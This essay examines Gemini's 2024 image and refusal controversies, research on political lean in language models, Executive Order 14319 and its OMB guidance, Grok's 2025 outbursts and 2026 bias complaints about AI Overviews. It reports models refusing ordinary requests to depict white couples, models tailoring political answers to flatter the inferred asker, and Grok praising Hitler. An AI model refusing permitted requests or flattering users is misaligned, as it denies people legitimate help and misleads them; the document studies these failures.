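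I think Albergotti's argument goes wrong in its conclusion, because a result can be unintended and still biased. If engineers trained a filter on examples of racist requests, and most of those examples asked for only white people, the filter might learn to treat the word "white" as a warning sign. Nobody would have planned to refuse requests for white couples, but the choice of examples would reflect what the engineers were worried about.

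If the rewriting ignored context, it should have put white and Black men among samurai, and white and Asian men among Zulu warriors. If it left those groups alone and changed only Vikings and popes, it was singling out white groups for correction. The posts that spread in February were mostly about people who had been white, so they can't show which of these happened. Engadget's test comes closest. It reports that the prompt for a Chinese couple "worked", while CNN's request for a white farmer produced farmers of several ethnicities. If the Chinese couple looked Chinese, Gemini was respecting one stated race and overriding another, but "worked" may mean only that a picture appeared. Twenty requests each for samurai, Zulu warriors and Vikings would have nearly answered the question, but users could no longer make them once Google switched the feature off.

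Fear of bad publicity could explain the direction of the errors, even if Google had no political agenda. Its reputation still suffered from a 2015 incident in which its photo software labeled Black people as gorillas. Another set of images showing mostly white people would have brought familiar headlines, while few people had yet seen the opposite mistake. A company that fears one of these mistakes much more than the other will build safeguards mainly against that one, even if few of its staff hold strong views about race. This explanation is close to the timidity that Thompson first suspected and then rejected, and it still faults Google's culture, though not for the reason Musk gave.

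### Too much AI ethics, or too little?

Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics itself. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, argued in Time in February 2024 that Google had failed to apply the field's lessons. She said developers should first ask who will use a system and for what, including misuse, and then work out the likely errors in each setting. A system built this way would try to tell whether a user wanted a historical scene or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. Gemini seemed to have a "one size fits all" approach. Mitchell credited its developers with foreseeing that the model would show too many white people, but faulted them for not foreseeing that users would ask for historical scenes. She guessed that the people best at anticipating such uses, often trained in social science or human-computer interaction, had less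 power than the engineers.

Solana's sources gave a different account, in which the Responsible AI team was the main advocate of the rewriting system. Mitchell could fairly reply that a team can have plenty of influence and still lack the skills she means, but that makes her claim hard to test without knowing who was on the team.

A sympathetic critic accepted that much of the failure was incompetence, but said that doing this work well requires an intention to honor the user's request, and that Gemini had overridden requests whose meaning was clear. The objection is strongest for CNN's request for a white farmer, which stated the race explicitly and needed no analysis of foreseeable uses to interpret. It is weaker for the popes, where interpreting the request correctly required some historical knowledge. Raghavan later accepted that Gemini should get both kinds of request right, but it is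 unknown whether anyone at Google had made this a requirement before the launch.

Mitchell writes that Google fired her and her co-lead after they reported on similar problems in language models. Google said at the time that she had broken its code of conduct. If her account is right, Google dismissed critics from opposite sides, Damore for attacking its diversity policies and Mitchell after a warning about bias. Staff who kept quiet about Gemini may have learned that any objection was risky, which would support Solana's claim of a general "culture of fear" better than it would support a purely political one.

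### Meta's similar errors

Meta's image generator had a similar problem to Google's. On 1 March, more than a week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Imagine, the generator in Facebook and Instagram, did not respond to the prompt "pope" but produced Black popes when asked for a group of popes. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and a request for professional American football players produced only women in uniform. On Instagram the tool blocked the words "Nazi" and "slave", so users could not easily reproduce the picture that had embarrassed Google most. Imagine was also much harder to find than Gemini, which may be why fewer people noticed.

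Meta's image generator produced more variety in some cases but not in all. In *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, Thorbecke described it failing when a user asked for people of two races.

Meta had different managers, a different personnel department and a different image model, so its errors weaken any explanation of the historical pictures that depends on something peculiar to Google. They don't weaken the claim that a culture shared across Silicon Valley was responsible, since Meta's staff may well have had the same worries and politics. A shared culture can explain why Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted more diverse pictures, but it can't by itself explain why OpenAI wrote a better instruction, which told ChatGPT to add variety only where the request left the matter open.

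Axios found that Meta blocked some words but reported no refusals that singled out white people. The comparison with Meta therefore applies to Gemini's pictures of popes and Founding Fathers, but not to its refusals to depict white couples. I think the historical pictures came mainly from a common industry practice that Google carried out badly. Something particular to Google, whether politics or a lopsided fear of bad publicity, is still a plausible explanation for the refusals.

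Some critics also made a prediction that we can now check. The former employees in The Free Press agreed that Google had squandered its lead in AI, and one senior engineer told Solana that it was "impossible to ship good products at Google". *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026) reported Google's figure of 900 million regular Gemini users, more than double the number a year earlier. This growth doesn't prove that Gemini is good, since Google can put it in front of people who already use its other products. Still, the growth is hard to explain if Google's culture made good products impossible, unless the culture changed after 2024. Solana thought such a change was possible because Brin might step in and save the company.

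## What "woke AI" means and how far this case supports it

People who call AI "woke" may mean that a company deliberately instructs its model to favor progressive aims, that a model leans left although nobody intended it to, or that AI products in general have such a bias. Gemini's failures support these three claims to very different degrees.

The pictures of popes and Founding Fathers are the best evidence of deliberate instruction. Krawczyk confirmed that Google wanted variety in its pictures. Without correction, image models usually draw too many white people, so an accidental bias in Imagen 2 would probably have produced the opposite mistake. But Krawczyk defended variety only for open-ended requests, and he justified it by pointing to Google's worldwide user base, as any global business might. Nobody has published an instruction to change the race of historical figures. The pictures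 show that Google built in a preference that many progressives share, but they don't show that it planned to rewrite history.

The refusals could support either deliberate instruction or an unintended lean. Raghavan denied that Google wanted such refusals but never explained how they arose.

Gemini's text answers are the best place to look for an unintended political lean, because a hidden request for diverse faces could not have caused them. The case covers only two AI products, Gemini and a Meta product that made similar pictures, so it is limited evidence about AI products in general.

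### Brin's admission

In early March 2024, Sergey Brin discussed Gemini's political lean with an audience at AGI House in San Francisco. "We haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases," he said, adding, "That's not our intention," according to Fox Business' *Google co-founder says company 'definitely messed up' on Gemini's image generation*. As a Google co-founder, Brin had little to gain by conceding that the product leaned left, so his concession is some evidence that it did. His denial of intent is weaker evidence, since any executive would have made it.

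Brin also said that Gemini was already "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". That figure is hard to interpret because Google could fix the prompts it had collected without removing whatever made the model lean. For example, when Business Insider repeated the question about Musk and Hitler, Gemini's response called the comparison "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate", as Entrepreneur reports. Google had fixed that answer while Brin still couldn't explain the model's lean.

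Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that anyone who tested a text model deeply, whether Google's, ChatGPT or Musk's Grok, would find answers that "feel far left". Researchers have since tested a similar claim.

### Measuring the lean across companies

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of language models. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 people then compared anonymous answers in pairs and rated their slant, producing 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

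On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. Raters saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they found the least slanted. On average, they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral. They rated the models of Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

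This method measures perceptions, and people can mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant. The researchers reduced that risk by asking about conflicts of values. An Alibaba model, for instance, produced an argument for abolishing the death penalty on the ground that human life is always valuable, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Facts alone can't settle that question, so a one-sided answer is a fair sign of a slant.

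Raters found a model's answers less biased, and also better, when it was told to be neutral. Given this instruction, a Google model replied that there was "no widespread consensus" on the death penalty and gave both sides. The same approach had worked badly when users asked Gemini about Musk and Hitler.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, also found a lean to the left, but it depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. They gave six models from five companies two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each survey question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents. When the models knew nothing about the asker, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the questions,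 a modest tilt given that a model with no lean would score about 50%. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the share was 75% to 82%.

The researchers then took the 500 most partisan questions and put a sentence about the asker in front of each.

| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
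| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted to the right, as the other models did. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), it moved from −1.31 to +0.50 when the person asking was a conservative Republican.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure flattery. When models were asked which answer the person behind a plain question wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, and they usually guessed that this person was a researcher or pollster. This suggests flattery, but a model might name the Democratic answer because it treats that answer as correct. The experiment's wording was also ambiguous, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative's view. The results count against a fixed ideology, but not against a leftward default for users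 who reveal nothing about themselves, which the researchers accept is real.

The ranking of companies changes with the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 tied for furthest left on the Political Compass Test under a plain prompt, yet Google's and DeepSeek's models were the only ones Americans had rated as neutral. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American voters on 46 survey questions and found Grok the most conservative on average, whereas the raters had put xAI near the left end. The studies tested different versions, which may explain some of this. The format probably explains more, since a multiple-choice test forces a model to pick a side, which it could avoid in a written answer. These studies don't establish which company's AI leans furthest left, but they all found that most models lean left by default.

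Part of the lean seems to exist before a company trains its model to hold a conversation. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) examined policy recommendations from finished chatbots and from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Both gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, but the skew was generally milder in the base models. This suggests that the lean comes from both the text that models learn from and the later training that companies control. That later training can add to the lean without a political plan, because the people who write and rate example answers can pass on their preferences unintentionally. However, the study used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which recommendations were left-leaning, and that model may have its own lean.

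Brin was therefore probably right that the lean was unintended and that Google's competitors had it too. If competitors shared the lean, Gemini's text answers are weaker evidence about Google in particular, and so weaker evidence for the culture explanation.

### From viral pictures to an executive order

J.D. Vance, one of the three senators who complained in June 2024 about Gemini's text answers, became vice president the following January. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. Its first example is plainly Gemini, though it doesn't name Google. The order says a major model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

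Gemini did produce the pictures, but the order presents a disputed cause as settled. Google has never confirmed that it trained a model to put diversity ahead of accuracy, and the most likely cause is a step that rewrote prompts. The order then describes "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. This closely matches Fox's tests of Gemini in February 2024, so the second model may also be Gemini.

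Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to favor no party and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

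The order's ban on building in judgments applies only when this is done "intentionally", so it covers deliberate instructions but not the unintended lean that researchers have measured. A hidden step that added diversity to prompts could fall under this ban, and pictures of female popes would also fail the order's test of historical accuracy. But the order defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so it doesn't automatically apply to an image model such as Imagen 2.

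The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, was due to issue guidance within 120 days. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, did so on 11 December, three weeks late. He repeated the definition of neutrality but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must now put compliance with both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must ask each supplier for at least four things:

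- its acceptable use policy
- a summary document on the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, details of safety filters, and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the supplier then pays to remove the model. For image generators, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. The rules are therefore looser for the kind of product that was the order's leading example, although a chatbot that rewrites prompts before passing them to an image model would probably be covered as a language model.

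Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert listed the guidance as in force when that deadline passed. The guidance expires two years after it was issued unless OMB decides otherwise, so by its own terms it still applies in December 2026.

The minimum requirements would probably not have caught Gemini's problem, because Google could have supplied all four items in February 2024 without revealing how it varied the people in its pictures. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) similarly criticized the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

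### Can a government require neutrality without taking a side?

A government that decides what counts as neutral can impose its own viewpoint. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration hasn't defined ideological bias, said how to measure it, or given guidance on how to keep the effort from "sliding into government censorship". He isn't defending the current models, since he helped run the study in which Americans rated most of them as left-leaning.

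The order's wording partly supports his objection. Its description of DEI in AI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a federal employee asked a model whether employers discriminate by race, the truth-seeking principle would seem to require the model to summarize research that found they do, but a cautious supplier might worry that this answer incorporates a forbidden concept. The order names no right-wing dogma, so a supplier has no similar reason to worry about errors in the other direction. Hall told Harrison that even neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, and that some facts and principles may matter more than whether people perceive a slant.

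Defenders can reply that the government is acting as a customer. The order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how private AI models work, and claims only a duty not to buy biased ones. It also required OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, without handing over the model. A company could keep a diversity instruction if it told its customers about it. Vought's later text is also more even-handed because it omits "such as DEI".

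The disclosure rule is the best part of this reply, because it deals with a real fault in Gemini. People who asked for a picture couldn't see what the software had added to their request. The argument that the government is merely a customer is weaker, because if a company sells much the same model to everyone, a federal buyer's preferences can affect what the public gets.

The guidance also sets no minimum standard for neutrality and leaves the judgment to each agency. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that this judgment could be arbitrary. An agency that puts plain survey questions to a model may find that it leans left, while one that introduces itself as conservative may find the same model right of center. The order is easier to defend when agencies insist on disclosure and accuracy than when an official has to decide whether an opinion is neutral.

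### Later cases that point the other way

If the claim about AI products in general is right, the same bias should keep appearing in other companies' models and in Google's later ones. On 28 August 2024, six months after the pause, Google announced the return of pictures of people with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers and only in English. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. In January 2026, Balestrio tested a later Google model with plain prompts and found the old bias toward white people.

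Grok is a harder test, because Musk promoted it as the alternative to "woke" AI. In May 2025 it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its system prompt. In early July xAI told Grok not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company apologized and published the prompt lines it blamed, which had been active for about 16 hours. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

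A few lines of instruction had pushed Grok to the opposite political extreme, so a progressive bias can't be unavoidable in AI. The direction of a model's bias depends partly on what the company tells it to do. Grok's case also supports a charitable reading of Google's. Hardly anyone thinks xAI wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler, and most people accept that a badly written correction went further than the company intended. The same reasoning applies to Google's images of Black Nazi soldiers. But both companies chose the direction of their corrections, so they bear some responsibility for the direction of the errors. Trump's order, signed about two weeks after Grok's posts, gives only examples of AI favoring progressive causes.

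In August 2026 people accused Google's AI of prejudice against Algerians, Muslims and others. Most of the complaints concerned AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google Search, and not the Gemini app. Users typed "I'm alone with a…" followed by a nationality. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the answers associated an Italian with "charm" and "animated conversation", but for an Algerian they included police numbers and a question about whether the user felt "in danger". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes a similar contrast between the answers for a Muslim and an Israeli. The answer for a Muslim reportedly included advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe.

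Like the Gemini pictures of 2024, these results began as screenshots of selected prompts. Not all of them fit the pattern; when asked about a Haitian, the tool replied that nationality made no difference. But journalists reproduced the contrast. The French outlet Next also put versions of the question to the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three gave more favorable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three flagged Romani people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude answered this way only after Next rephrased the statement as a question.

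Google agreed that the results were "not what they should be" and said that no single group was affected. It also said that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call* (2026), which cites the magazine Futurism. That fits one odd result, a warning about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach. But every query included the word, even the harmless one about a Briton, so it can't explain why queries about some nationalities produced a warning and others produced a suggestion to make tea. Raghavan's account of the 2024 refusals also didn't explain why the system treated groups differently. By 26 August the prompts no longer produced the same answers.

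These complaints don't refute the studies of political lean. Most models do lean left by default on policy questions, but a model can choose the Democratic answer on a survey about immigration and still associate Algerians with danger, because it may have learned both from its training text. The complaints do undermine the idea that AI products consistently favor the groups progressives want to protect. Google's own products erred against white couples in 2024 and against Algerians in 2026.
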